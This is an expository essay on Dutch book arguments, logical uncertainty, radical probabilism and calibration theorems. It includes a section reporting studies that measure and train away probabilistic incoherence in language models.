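A Dutch book has to win in every possible outcome, so whether a set of bets qualifies depends on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose Forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that 8,633 is prime. A bookie who knows that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can sell Forecaster a ticket on the claim for 0.70 and never have to pay out. By the strict definition this is a Dutch book, because 8,633 has the same factors in every possible world. But the bookie won by knowing something that Forecaster didn't, like someone who bets on a race after hearing the result.

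### What Forecaster knows how to infer

In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking pointed out that someone can know *A*, know that *A* implies *B*, and know how to draw the conclusion, yet not know *B* because they haven't drawn it. He therefore replaced logical possibility with possibility for a particular person, which covers whatever that person doesn't yet know to be false.

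On this view, Forecaster has to be certain only of claims it knows to be true, and has to add the probabilities of two claims only if it knows they are incompatible. The bookie has to win in every case that Forecaster hasn't ruled out. Until Forecaster does the division, 8,633 could be prime, and the bookie would lose 0.30 if it were. The division rules that case out, and after that a probability of 0.7 that the number is prime is irrational. Giving 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain is still a mistake for anyone who knows that exactly one of the two will happen.

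This removes the demand for logical omniscience, but it is very lenient. A forecaster who never works anything out rules nothing out, so no bookie can show that the forecaster is incoherent. If a forecaster has a calculator and a lot of money riding on 8,633, one could criticize the decision not to calculate, but the probability of 0.7 remains acceptable until the calculation is done. What a person knows how to infer is also hard to state exactly, and it varies from person to person.

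### A bookie who knows the next update

Hacking noticed another gap in the ordinary Dutch book argument. It concerns bets made at one time, so it doesn't cover how Forecaster should change its probabilities later. David Lewis found an argument that does, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. It treats the probability of rain given a falling barometer as the fair price of a ticket on rain that the seller refunds if the barometer doesn't fall.

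Suppose Forecaster gives 0.5 to the barometer falling tonight and 0.6 to rain tomorrow given that it falls. Under Bayes' rule, Forecaster should move to 0.6 for rain on seeing it fall. Suppose it will move to 0.4 instead, and the bookie knows this. The bookie can then do the following:

1. Before the reading, sell Forecaster a ticket worth 1 if it rains, for 0.60, refundable if the barometer doesn't fall.
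2. At the same time, sell Forecaster a ticket worth 0.20 if the barometer falls, for 0.10.
3. If the barometer falls, buy back the rain ticket at Forecaster's new price of 0.40.

Forecaster loses 0.10 whether or not the barometer falls. If it falls, Forecaster loses 0.20 on the rain ticket and gains 0.10 on the other. If it doesn't fall, Forecaster gets the refund and loses 0.10 on the other ticket.

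If Forecaster were going to move to 0.8, the bookie would have to decide before the reading to take the opposite side of every bet. A bookie who doesn't know which way Forecaster will move can't be sure of winning. Demski (2020) concludes in *Radical Probabilism* that the argument supports Bayes' rule only for a reasoner who knows in advance how it will update. The argument also assumes that Forecaster ends up certain of what the barometer did.

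The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped both assumptions and called the result *radical probabilism*. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he still counts himself a Bayesian, though not by Hacking's definition. His best-known rule deals with uncertain observations. Suppose Forecaster glimpses the barometer in bad light and becomes 80% sure that it has fallen. If the probability of rain is 0.6 given a fall and 0.1 otherwise, the new probability of rain is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. When Forecaster is certain of the reading, Jeffrey's rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

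The results can depend on the order of the observations. Take two claims that each have probability 0.5 and agree with each other 80% of the time. If one observation moves the second claim to 0.6 and another then moves the first to 0.6, the second ends at about 0.62. In the reverse order, the first ends at about 0.62 and the second at 0.6. Jeffrey regarded this as a defect. One remedy, which Judea Pearl also favoured, is to record how strongly each observation favours the claim, as a ratio, and calculate the new probability from that ratio. The order then makes no difference.

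Jeffrey's rule still leaves the probability of rain given a falling barometer unchanged. This property is called *rigidity*, and radical probabilism doesn't require it either. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that rigid updating goes wrong when people learn that something is true and, in the process, change their minds about what makes it true. For example, someone who sees a cricket ball on the carpet might learn that a window is broken and stop suspecting that a storm broke it. A traditional Bayesian would answer that this person learned about both the ball and the window, and should condition on both.

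### Changing one's mind by thinking longer

Demski finds radical probabilism hard to motivate from uncertain observations alone, and thinks its real use is for logical uncertainty. A mathematician shown a convincing proof that P = NP might not know what to think until they had studied it. Forecaster might run a quick test that gives strong evidence that a number is prime, and raise its probability that the number is prime without becoming certain. Such changes may come from a definite procedure, but Forecaster can't tell the procedure's result before running it.

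Avoiding Dutch books still constrains a reasoner like this. Suppose Forecaster gives a claim probability 0.5 today and expects its probability tomorrow to be 0.4 on average. A bookie can sell Forecaster a ticket on the claim for 0.50 and pay Forecaster 0.40 for a certificate that pays an amount equal to tomorrow's probability. Tomorrow, the certificate pays exactly enough to buy the ticket back, so the bookie keeps 0.10 without needing to predict how Forecaster's probability would change. Forecaster can still change its probability, but today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

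This condition doesn't distinguish good reasons for changing beliefs from bad ones. Demski imagines a pill that scrambles a person's beliefs, and argues that a radical probabilist would refuse it because they trust their own continued thinking and have no reason to trust the pill. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski replied that it doesn't, but that it is a sensible way to interpret them. A rule against sure losses therefore has to be supplemented with a separate account of good reasoning.

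A traditional Bayesian can also describe any change of mind as conditioning, by treating "my calculation came out this way" as the evidence. Demski accepts this but thinks it achieves little, because the reasoner has to find the new probability by some other method before anyone can choose evidence that fits it.

The more serious difficulty is that if Forecaster is a program, a bookie with a faster computer can run a copy of it. If the bookie finds that Forecaster will lower a probability from 0.5 to 0.3 tomorrow, it can sell Forecaster a ticket for 0.50 today and buy it back for 0.30 tomorrow. Radical probabilism therefore protects a program only if something limits the bookie's computation. Demski responds by limiting bookies to polynomial time, as logical induction does, and worrying about those whose profits grow without bound, even if they risk money along the way.

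### Bookies who combine only a few claims

Limiting computation also changes what it takes for probabilities to be coherent at a single time. Suppose Forecaster has given probabilities to a list of sentences built from basic claims with "and", "or" and "not". These probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the combinations of true and false basic claims gives every sentence its stated probability. There are more than 10¹⁵ such combinations for fifty basic claims.

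The standard result is from 1988, when Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved that checking coherence is *NP-complete*. This means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no program can check every list of probabilities for coherence in polynomial time. To see why, suppose Forecaster gives probability 1 to every clue in a logic puzzle. These probabilities are coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can check coherence can tell which puzzles are solvable.

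Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, therefore considers bookies who may combine at most *k* related claims in one set of bets. Suppose Forecaster states these probabilities, where "if *A* then *B*" is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false:

- P(*A*) = 0.6
- P(if *A* then *B*) = 0.9
- P(*B*) = 0.3

A bookie who can bet on only two of these claims can't be sure of winning. *A* and *B* are logically independent, so any two probabilities for them are coherent. *B* implies the conditional and is no more probable than it, as coherence requires. Not-*A* also implies the conditional, and its probability of 0.4 is below the conditional's 0.9.

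The three claims are incoherent together. If the conditional has probability 0.9, then "*A* and not-*B*" has probability 0.1. Since *A* has probability 0.6, this leaves 0.5 for "*A* and *B*", so *B* must have probability at least 0.5, not 0.3. A bookie allowed to bet on all three claims sells Forecaster one ticket on *A* and one on the conditional, and buys one on *B*. The bookie collects 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.2 at the start.

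| *A* | *B* | Bookie pays on *A* | Bookie pays on the conditional | Bookie receives on *B* | Final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| true | false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| false | true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| false | false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The bookie gains at least 0.2 whatever happens. Since the bets cover three tickets, the guaranteed profit is about 0.067 per unit of total stake, the measure used in the studies below. This is also the smallest change that makes the probabilities coherent, if the size of a change is the most that any one probability moves. Moving each of the three by 0.067, to 0.533, 0.833 and 0.367, is enough.

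Dragonevskiy shows that resisting all such limited bookies is equivalent to *local coherence*. For each group of up to *k* related claims, some distribution must reproduce the probabilities in that group, but different groups may need different distributions. The proof applies the Dutch book theorem and its converse to one group at a time, because only the combinations of a group's claims that can be true together matter to a bookie confined to that group. For a fixed *k*, a program can do all these checks in polynomial time. A thousand claims contain about 166 million groups of three, which a computer can check.

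A bookie who can use at most *k* claims at once will miss some inconsistencies, however large *k* is. For example, suppose at most one of ten raffle tickets can win, and a forecaster gives each ticket a probability of 0.05 but is certain that one of the ten will win. Any ten of these eleven probabilities are coherent together, because some value for the eleventh would make the full set coherent. A bookie who can use all eleven claims buys the ten tickets for 0.50 in total, sells the claim that one of them wins for 1, and keeps 0.50 whatever the outcome.

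Checking small groups of claims can still constrain long arguments. Suppose Forecaster gives 0.99 to a premise and to each of ten conditionals that lead from it to a conclusion. The doubts add up to at most 0.11, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.89. If Forecaster gives it 0.5 and has also stated probabilities for the intermediate claims, the probabilities in at least one step must be incoherent, and a bookie limited to three claims can exploit them. This lower bound limits only how much confidence Forecaster can lose along the way. In the example with *A* and *B*, any probability for *B* from 0.5 to 0.9 would be coherent, so Forecaster could be more confident of the conclusion than of the premise.

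### Dutch books against language models

Language models are a convenient test of these ideas because they state probabilities when asked. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) predicted that bookies could exploit the models, because a model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation may not add up to 1, and it may assign different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences.

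In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on next-day returns for 100 stock-date pairs. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, such as "the return falls in one of the middle two ranges". They asked each question in a fresh session. With only four basic outcomes, the most profitable Dutch book is easy to find, so their bookie could use all 14 answers at once.

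Every model was incoherent. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can't explain even the 0.002. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.40 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Randomness wasn't the main cause either, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

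Andrews and Sarkar also varied the questions put to GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions that linked two stocks or several days raised the profit, as did tightening the logical links between a fixed number of questions. Irrelevant remarks from the user could also make the answers less coherent. One such remark was that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and among the most damaging was that their gut feeling was about 70%. But when the researchers asked all 14 questions in one query, the incoherence almost vanished.

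In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same contrast on questions about world events from the ForecastBench benchmark. Asked in separate chats, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and 55% that a non-Democrat would. It also gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and 80% that it would control at least 75%.

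Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B on 30 scenarios involving negations, nested events and rewordings. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and scenario type produced coherence violations in more than half the scenarios. Within a single chat, the rate was 10% for Gemini, and Gemma had one violation in 30. The test counts any discrepancy, however small, and one of its supposedly equivalent pairs asks whether courts will "block" or "strike down" a rule, which are not quite the same. Even so, the difference between separate chats and a single chat is large. These models can mostly keep their answers consistent when the earlier answers are in the same chat, so a bookie does much better by collecting answers from separate chats.

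Dragonevskiy tested this with four smaller models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family plus SmolLM3, using bookies limited to two or three claims. The question formats included yes/no questions in Russian and true/false questions in English.

| Model | Median profit within one format | Average profit across the two formats | Claims with profit above 0.25 across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
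| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.25 across formats means the model's two probabilities for the same claim differed by 0.5. Within one format, median profits were low overall, but the model had some trouble with negation, and the median profit there against the 7B model was still about 0.1 in English. The same model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit against it on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for bets on two claims.

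Dragonevskiy's explanation is that models learn to imitate many authors who disagree. Suppose half the authors in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and that style identifies an author's camp 80% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when asked in one style and 0.2 when asked in the other. A bookie can buy a ticket at 0.2, sell one at 0.8 and keep 0.6. More training text of the same kind would not help, since the model already imitates its authors correctly. Style is evidence about who is writing, but a bookie's choice of phrasing is not evidence about the claim. The gap between formats fits this explanation, although Dragonevskiy identified the pattern only after seeing the results.

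### Training against the bookie

Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5B model with a penalty equal to the profit of the best two-claim bookie. The median profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a version trained only to answer factual questions. But in two of the four training runs, the profit fell because the model's answers no longer depended on the facts. This collapse took two forms. Either every probability drifted to 0.5, or the model gave probabilities near 0 or 1 that were consistent with one another but did not match the truth.

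Adding a Brier-score penalty on claims whose truth was known mostly fixed this. Over ten runs, the bookie's median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 without either penalty, and its average profit across formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, compared with 83%. The Brier penalty alone reduced the profit on negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the gap between formats, so that improvement came from the bookie. The trained model also became more coherent on groups of three claims about order, such as "if *x* is taller than *y* and *y* is taller than *z*, then *x* is taller than *z*", although it had trained only against bets on two claims.

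With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7B model collapsed to 51% accuracy. A weaker bookie penalty or a stronger Brier penalty avoided this in four further runs.

The 7B model had a related problem before any of this training, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 to almost everything, including claims about invented people and things. A bookie can't profit from such answers as long as they are consistent, so the bookie's near-zero profit within one format partly reflects the model's overconfidence. SmolLM3 was more confident about real things than invented ones, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

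### Coherence and accuracy

Moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent one, measured by squared distance, makes it more accurate in every possible outcome, as measured by the Brier score. Dragonevskiy extends this known result to local coherence. In the example with *A* and *B*, moving to 0.533, 0.833 and 0.367 reduces the total squared error by at least 0.013. The forecasts can still be poor after this change. If *A* is true and *B* is false, the error only falls from 1.060 to 1.047.

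The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. When Dragonevskiy adjusted the untrained 1.5B model's answers to make them coherent, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of rewordings. When two answers to the same question disagree, the adjustment can make the right one wrong.

Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the bookie's guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 across the models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would affect their Brier scores.

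A coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong, like the one who expected rain in the desert every morning. A bookie who insists on a sure win can't profit from such errors, however much computing power they have.

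## Does updating by Bayes' rule make a forecaster calibrated?

A coherent forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule is certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. But this certainty comes from the forecaster's own probabilities, and the forecaster may still turn out to be miscalibrated.

### Dawid's theorem

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives Forecaster a single probability distribution over everything it might ever observe. Each evening, its forecast for tomorrow is the conditional probability of rain given everything it has seen so far, including whether it rained today. To check the forecasts, someone selects test days by any rule that includes or excludes each day before anyone sees its weather. The rule can be "days with a forecast between 0.29 and 0.31" or "days after two dry days", but not "days on which it rains".

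By the theorem, Forecaster's distribution gives probability 1 to the event that, if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the fraction of rainy days and the average forecast over the first *n* selected days tends to 0 as *n* grows.

The rule need not be computable. Because there are only countably many computable rules, Forecaster is also certain of passing all the computable tests at once. But it can't be certain of passing every possible test at once, because some fixed list of dates will contain only rainy days.

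To prove this, suppose a bettor buys 1/*n* of a ticket on the *n*-th selected day, at Forecaster's price. Forecaster considers each purchase fair, so the expected gain is 0, and the variance of the gain is at most 1/(4*n*²). The variances never add up to more than π²/24, or about 0.41. By a standard theorem about fair games, the bettor's running total converges to a finite value with probability 1. If the frequency of rain stayed 0.1 above the average forecast, the total would grow like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. Forecaster must therefore give that outcome probability 0.

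This argument doesn't depend on how the weather behaves. If the desert forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.99 every morning treats the days as independent, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on 99% of them.

A coherent forecaster remains certain that it will be calibrated even after a bad record. Suppose that each evening it states its median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, so that it gives probability 1/2 to the maximum being higher. Each median already takes the earlier results into account, so coherence requires the forecaster to treat the results as independent tosses of a fair coin. Even after a year in which 80% of the maxima were above the stated median, it gives probability 1/2 to tomorrow's being above. It can raise its medians after a warm spell, but only as its original distribution prescribed. If it then adjusts its forecast again because of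 its poor record, it gives two different probabilities to the same event on the same information. Dawid concludes that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent.

Dawid found this troubling because he was attracted to what Dennis Lindley named Cromwell's rule. Dawid took the rule to forbid giving probability 0 to any possibility worth taking seriously, and miscalibration is clearly such a possibility. He proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a diagnostic program, and modify or replace them when they conflict with experience. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve calibration either. In a published comment on the article, Joseph Kadane asked which finite record should trigger the change, given that Forecaster has already stated how it would respond to every possible record.

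### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. In one of his examples, a Bayesian sees a binary sequence bit by bit and judges whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite string could begin a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one. Suppose the Bayesian is open-minded, meaning that further data could always move its probability for "periodic" to either side of one half. An adversary can then show bits from a periodic sequence until the probability is above one half, continue with bits from a non-periodic one until it is below, and repeat this forever. The Bayesian never settles on an answer, yet its prior gives probability 0 to such failures. Someone might reasonably adopt a prior while thinking there is some chance that it will mislead them forever, and Belot objects that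 Bayesianism doesn't allow this.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* extends the charge to calibration. The argument can be put as a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of any finite length to a record of snowy and snowless days. The first player wants Forecaster to be calibrated both on days with a forecast of at least one half and on days with a lower one. The second wants to prevent this, and on each turn makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half. By continuing long enough, the second player can make the average error in one of the two groups at least 0.25. The first player can repair the record, but the second can ruin it again on the next turn. Because the second player can always win, the set of sequences on which Forecaster is calibrated is what topologists call *meagre*, or negligibly small. In this sense, on a typical sequence, every computable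 forecaster fails to be calibrated.

It would be strange to expect what is "typical" in this sense. The spoiler could just as well add a long run of snow and then a much longer run without it, so the frequency of snow in a typical sequence swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Someone who thought that typical sequences were likely would have to expect weather like that. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object on these grounds that Belot's topological conditions are self-defeating. They propose that a modest Bayesian lets new facts resolve disputes with rivals. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never endorsed conditions that strong and that a more compelling version of his argument is available. The objection weakens the claim that failure is to be expected, but not the complaint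 that Bayesians are not allowed even a small doubt.

*Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) argues that Bayesians may have any degree of doubt if they don't require countable additivity, which extends the addition law to infinitely many incompatible claims. Dawid, however, believed that his general conclusion would still hold without countable additivity, if suitably interpreted. A program may be unable to drop countable additivity, since *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild 2026) proves that no probability measure that is only finitely additive is computable.

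Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, thinks the worry largely disappears if one considers large but finite numbers of observations. Over 100 days, a coherent forecaster who always says 0.5 gives a probability of about 3.5% to an average error above 0.1 in either direction. That is more modest than certainty, but over 10,000 days, no coherent forecaster in Dawid's setting can give such an error a probability above 3 in 10⁸⁷. These figures come from the forecaster's own distribution, so they can be far too low if that distribution is wrong.

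### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly in front of a Bayesian who considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Both start with probability 1/2. Each head doubles the odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them, so when there have been *k* more heads than tails, the odds are 2^*k* to 1. The forecast for the next toss is the average of 2/3 and 1/3, weighted by these odds:

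P(heads) = (2^*k* × 2/3 + 1/3) / (2^*k* + 1)

| Heads minus tails (*k*) | Odds on 2/3 | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 : 1,024 | 0.334 |
| −3 | 1 : 8 | 0.370 |
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 : 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 8 : 1 | 0.630 |
| 5 | 32 : 1 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 1,024 : 1 | 0.666 |

After 10,000 tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically around 100. The chance that it is at least 6 is about 96%, and the forecast is then within about 0.005 of 1/3 or 2/3. Half of all tosses land heads whatever the forecast, so events given a probability near 2/3 happen half the time, as do those given a probability near 1/3. This error of about 1/6 never goes away. The Bayesian also keeps switching between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. With 100 more heads than tails, the odds on 2/3 are about 10³⁰ to 1, but tails eventually take the lead and the odds then favour 1/3.

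The errors in the two groups don't even cancel reliably, because one side often leads for nearly all of a long series of tosses. There is about a 41% chance that heads lead for less than a tenth of the series or more than nine tenths, which puts the average forecast below 0.37 or above 0.63.

A bettor who believes the coin is fair can exploit this, for example by betting half the capital on heads and half on tails at each toss. If *p* is the forecast probability of heads, this multiplies the capital by 0.5/*p* after heads and by 0.5/(1 − *p*) after tails. If 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the capital grows by a factor of (9/8)⁵⁰, or about 361.

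The Bayesian goes wrong because this example violates *realizability*, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. If the Bayesian had initially given the fair coin a probability of 1%, those 100 tosses would have raised it to about 78%, and 200 tosses with 100 heads would have raised it above 99.9%.

Dawid shows more generally that, under weak conditions, a prior spread over a whole model gives calibrated forecasts if the model contains the true process. One such prior treats every bias of the coin between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its forecast after *r* heads in *n* tosses is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which approaches the frequency of heads whenever that frequency settles. But if heads and tails alternate, the forecasts approach 0.5 and look calibrated over all the tosses but not over those that follow a head, which are all tails.

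A Bayesian can become ever more confident of a false hypothesis even if their prior is spread widely enough to give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. David Freedman showed this in the 1960s for processes with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### Two calibrated forecasters must agree

Passing every computable test is therefore a much stronger condition than matching frequencies overall. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) shows that if two computable forecasters are both calibrated on the same sequence under every computable selection rule, the difference between their forecasts tends to 0.

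To see why, suppose that one forecaster's probability exceeds the other's by more than 0.1 on infinitely many days. A program can run both forecasters and select exactly those days. The forecasters' average probabilities on those days differ by more than 0.1, so the frequency of rain can't approach both, and at least one forecaster fails the test.

In the coin example, a forecaster who always forecasts 0.5 passes all the computable tests with probability 1. The two-hypothesis Bayesian's forecasts keep differing from 0.5 by nearly 1/6, so the Bayesian must fail at least one of these tests. For example, it fails the test that selects the tosses where its forecast is above 0.6.

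Dawid suggests treating the agreed values as the objectively correct probabilities for that particular sequence, without appealing to repeated trials. They are correct only relative to the forecasters' information, so forecasters who also see a barometer may agree on different values from those who know only the past weather. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, later used such tests in an account of how experience can falsify probabilistic theories.

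The theorem doesn't guarantee that any computable forecaster passes, and Mark Schervish showed that on uncountably many sequences every computable forecaster fails even the simple test with forecasts above and below one half. Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian gives those sequences a total probability of 0, so they are still rare in one sense. Belot's game was partly an answer to Dawid, since it makes the same sequences typical.

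### Computable Bayesians and random sequences

Knowing that the prior gives failure probability 0 doesn't tell us on which sequences failure occurs. For computable priors, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024) answer that question in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* for a related kind of success, in which a Bayesian's estimates of some quantity approach its true value.

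The answer uses tests of randomness. A *Schnorr test* gives every infinite sequence a score, which may be infinite. A program approximates the score by raising a lower bound as it reads more of the sequence, and the average score under the prior must be a finite, computable number. For a fair coin, the number of heads before the first tail is such a score, with an average of 1. An endless run of heads has an infinite score. A sequence is *Schnorr random* relative to a prior if no Schnorr test gives it an infinite score.

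Huttegger and colleagues prove that, apart from a weak side condition, the Schnorr random sequences are exactly those on which the Bayesian's estimate of every such score converges to the true value. Convergence fails only on sequences that a program could identify as atypical by the Bayesian's own standards. On some random sequences, a program can compute how many observations are enough for any desired accuracy. This isn't possible in general for a wider class of scores, whose average must be finite but need not be computable, because the speed of convergence can encode the halting problem.

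Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, use these results against sceptics such as Belot. The results show that the failures are not arbitrary. But the fair coin's tosses are not random relative to the prior with biases 1/3 and 2/3, which assigns probability 1 to the frequency of heads approaching one of those two values. So the theorem guarantees nothing for a forecaster with that prior. It still requires a form of realizability, because the data must be random relative to the forecaster's own prior.

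The same idea helps explain when Bayesians with different priors come to agree. Zaffora Blando argues in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* that two Bayesians who count the same sequences as random can be seen as expecting the same large-scale regularities in the data.

### Universal induction

No computable prior can include every process that a program can describe, because Dawid's Nature, which makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half, is itself a program whenever the forecaster is one. Ray Solomonoff's predictor, from the 1960s, comes close to including them all, but it is not computable. It mixes hypotheses in the form of programs, and gives a weight of about 2^−*K* to a hypothesis whose shortest description is *K* bits long.

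The predictor then *dominates* each hypothesis, meaning that it assigns any data at least 2^−*K* times the probability that the hypothesis assigns. A hypothesis with a 20-bit description can therefore give the data at most about a million times the probability that the predictor gives, however much data arrives. If a computable process generates the data, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

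Solomonoff's mixture has to include some programs that stop partway and leave part of their probability unassigned, because no program can pick out exactly the ones that always give the next probability. As a result, the predictor's forecasts are only limit computable.

Solomonoff's predictor can also fail when only part of the data follows a rule. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes an example by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. They choose the odd-numbered bits using the predictor's own forecasts, so that its probability for the correct copy does not converge to 1.

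The list does contain a hypothesis that copies at even positions and treats the odd bits as coin tosses, but its losses on the odd bits can cancel its gains on the even ones. A hypothesis that copied at even positions and matched the predictor's forecasts everywhere else would avoid those losses, but it isn't on the list because no program can compute those forecasts. Lattimore and colleagues showed that rescaling the forecasts so that the two probabilities for each bit add up to 1 fixes the problem for exact rules like this one.

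### Calibration with a reflective oracle

Kusum's predictor can use its own forecasts to build hypotheses. It relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that toss coins and may consult the same oracle. A program can ask whether some program, given the data so far, prints 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

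The random answers prevent the usual contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and either answer is allowed. The oracle also assigns the probability left over when a program might run forever.

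With such an oracle, the class of hypotheses contains a predictor that dominates every hypothesis in it. The class therefore also contains the hypothesis that copies at even positions and follows the predictor elsewhere. If the predictor kept giving the correct copy a probability well below 1, this hypothesis would outperform it by an unlimited factor, which would contradict dominance. So the predictor's probability for the correct copy tends to 1, however Adversary chooses the other bits.

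The same method gives calibration. Suppose a computable function *w* assigns each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. For example, the weight could be 1 for forecasts from 0.71 to 0.79 and fall steadily to 0 at 0.7 and 0.8. Kusum proves that for any such function and on every sequence, if the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average of outcome minus forecast tends to 0. In the example, the weighted frequency of 1s then ends up arbitrarily close to the range from 0.7 to 0.8.

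The proof turns a suspicious bettor into a hypothesis:

1. Take a small number *y* and change each forecast *p* to *p* + *y* *w*(*p*) *p*(1 − *p*). With *y* = 0.1 and full weight, a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.816.
2. A program can compute the new forecasts from the old ones, so this hypothesis is in the class, and dominance limits how far it can outperform the predictor.
3. Its advantage is the product of the factors 1 + *y* *w*(*p*)(outcome − *p*), which is also the capital of a bettor who buys *y* *w*(*p*) tickets per unit of capital. This capital therefore never exceeds some constant *C*.
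4. As in the calculation by Vovk and colleagues, the weighted average error is then at most *y* + ln *C*/(*yW*), where *W* is the total weight. A negative *y* gives the same kind of limit in the other direction.
5. As *W* grows, the second term vanishes. Since *y* can be as small as one likes, the average error tends to 0.

Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can be in Dawid's strict sense. Kusum's predictor is coherent and follows Bayes' rule, but it passes a milder test. The weights in this test must be computable, so they can't jump from 0 to 1 at a forecast of exactly one half, as the weights in Belot's test do. Against Dawid's Nature, all the predictor's forecasts eventually lie within any chosen margin of one half. Otherwise it would fail the milder test, because infinitely many forecasts clearly above one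 half would be followed by dry days, or infinitely many clearly below it by rain. The predictor still fails Belot's test, since forecasts just above one half are always followed by dry days and those just below by rain. The milder test doesn't detect this error because weights that change gradually can't separate the two groups.

No program can produce these forecasts. The oracle can be limit computable, but then there is no way to tell when a guess at its answers is final. The guarantee also concerns the infinite long run, and *C* depends on how long a description the altered hypothesis needs. Garrabrant and colleagues had already proved related properties for logical inductors, which are computable. Kakade and Foster showed, with a deterministic forecasting method, that calibration against gradual weights doesn't by itself require an oracle. With the oracle, a single Bayesian predictor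 is calibrated in this sense and also learns every computable rule that part of the data obeys.

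## How can a forecaster stay calibrated against an adversary with no limits?

Dawid's Nature, which makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half, prevents any forecaster that follows a fixed rule from being calibrated, whether or not the rule is Bayesian. It always rains after a forecast of 0.4, so the gap between forecast and frequency is 0.6, and it never rains after a forecast of 0.7, so the gap there is 0.7. The gap is at least 0.5 for every forecast, so the calibration error, measured here as the average gap, is also at least 0.5. In 1985, Oakes and Dawid published versions of this *diagonal argument*, in which Nature builds a sequence that disagrees with Forecaster every day.

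Suppose Forecaster gives rain a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* rainy days out of *n*, a rule that works well for a coin of unknown bias.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

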